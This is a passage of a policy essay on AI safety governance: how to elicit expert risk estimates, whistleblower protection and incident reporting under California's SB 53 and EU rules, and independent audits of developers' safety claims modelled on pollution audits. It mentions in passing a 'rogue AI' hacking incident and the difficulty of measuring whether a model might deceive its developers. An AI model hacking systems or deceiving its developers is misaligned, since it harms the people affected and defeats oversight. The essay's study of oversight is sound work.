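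Their other proposal is to ask experts routinely for every risk they see, including unlikely ones. An expert who answers a standard question can't easily be accused of seeking attention. Routine requests also reach people who aren't worried. Suppose 95 out of 100 experts think a disaster has a 1% chance, and five think it has a 20% chance. Only the five might call an anonymous hotline, which would give the impression that experts put the risk at 20%. An agency that asked all 100 would get an average estimate of just under 2%, and would also learn that a minority disagrees sharply.

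An anonymous channel alone therefore makes experts less likely to stay silent but risks more false alarms, while a routine request can correct both errors. But if experts expect blame for any danger they leave out, they will list everything, much as companies do in filings for investors. Asking for a probability beside each item would make it harder to list everything, since an expert who put 20% beside every item would soon lose credibility. Caviola and colleagues did not test either proposal in a working institution.

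### Whistleblower protection and incident reporting

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that this was little help to the OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes further by barring developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, even if no law has been broken. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous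 internal channel. The "reasonable cause" standard is useful because it protects employees whose warnings turn out to be wrong, as long as they had good grounds for them.

The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who sees a danger may be left out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. Even a protected employee may struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

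SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to notify the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines an incident narrowly, and the definition left out a hacking incident involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This may be because most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a serious near miss may not count. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they are much more useful for learning how often things go wrong.

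Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new AI safety rules for California in September, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

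Federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal in August 2026, and Congress wasn't moving quickly on AI safety in general. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three other AI bills in September, none with a timetable for a vote.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" in the European Union have had to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten days for a death. EU whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act, but an employee worried about a danger that breaks no rule has less protection.

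Whistleblower protection makes a false alarm less damaging for the person who raises it, and a reporting duty makes silence more damaging for the company. Both therefore encourage more warnings, which helps only if insiders currently say too little. A needless report does little public harm when it goes to an agency instead of the press, but too many could make the serious ones harder to spot. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. In principle this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but a prosecutor is much more likely to act on a false reassurance after someone has been hurt.

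### Outside review of developers' claims

An outside reviewer can identify overly reassuring claims, as METR did with Anthropic's public arguments about risk. But Anthropic decided how much METR could see and publish, and a company that disliked such a review could decline the next one.

The best evidence on who should pay and control a reviewer comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories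 they audited polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

Copying this for AI would be difficult. Measurements of chimney smoke are easy to repeat, but reviewers disagree about how to measure whether a model might deceive its developers. Few people have the skills to review these models, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. Still, a regulator could collect a fee from every large developer, choose the reviewers itself and have a second team repeat part of the work. The regulator, not the company, could also decide which redactions are needed to protect trade secrets.

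Reviewers who are independent of the company can still be blamed for their judgments. If a reviewer says a model is safe and it then causes a disaster, the reviewer's reputation may never recover, but a reviewer who calls the evidence "inadequate" is rarely proved wrong. Reviewers paid by donors who worry about AI may have a further reason to sound alarmed. A regulator could ask reviewers for probabilities of specific events, such as whether users will defeat a safeguard within three months, and score the answers. Habitual exaggeration would then damage a reviewer's record as much as being too easily reassured.
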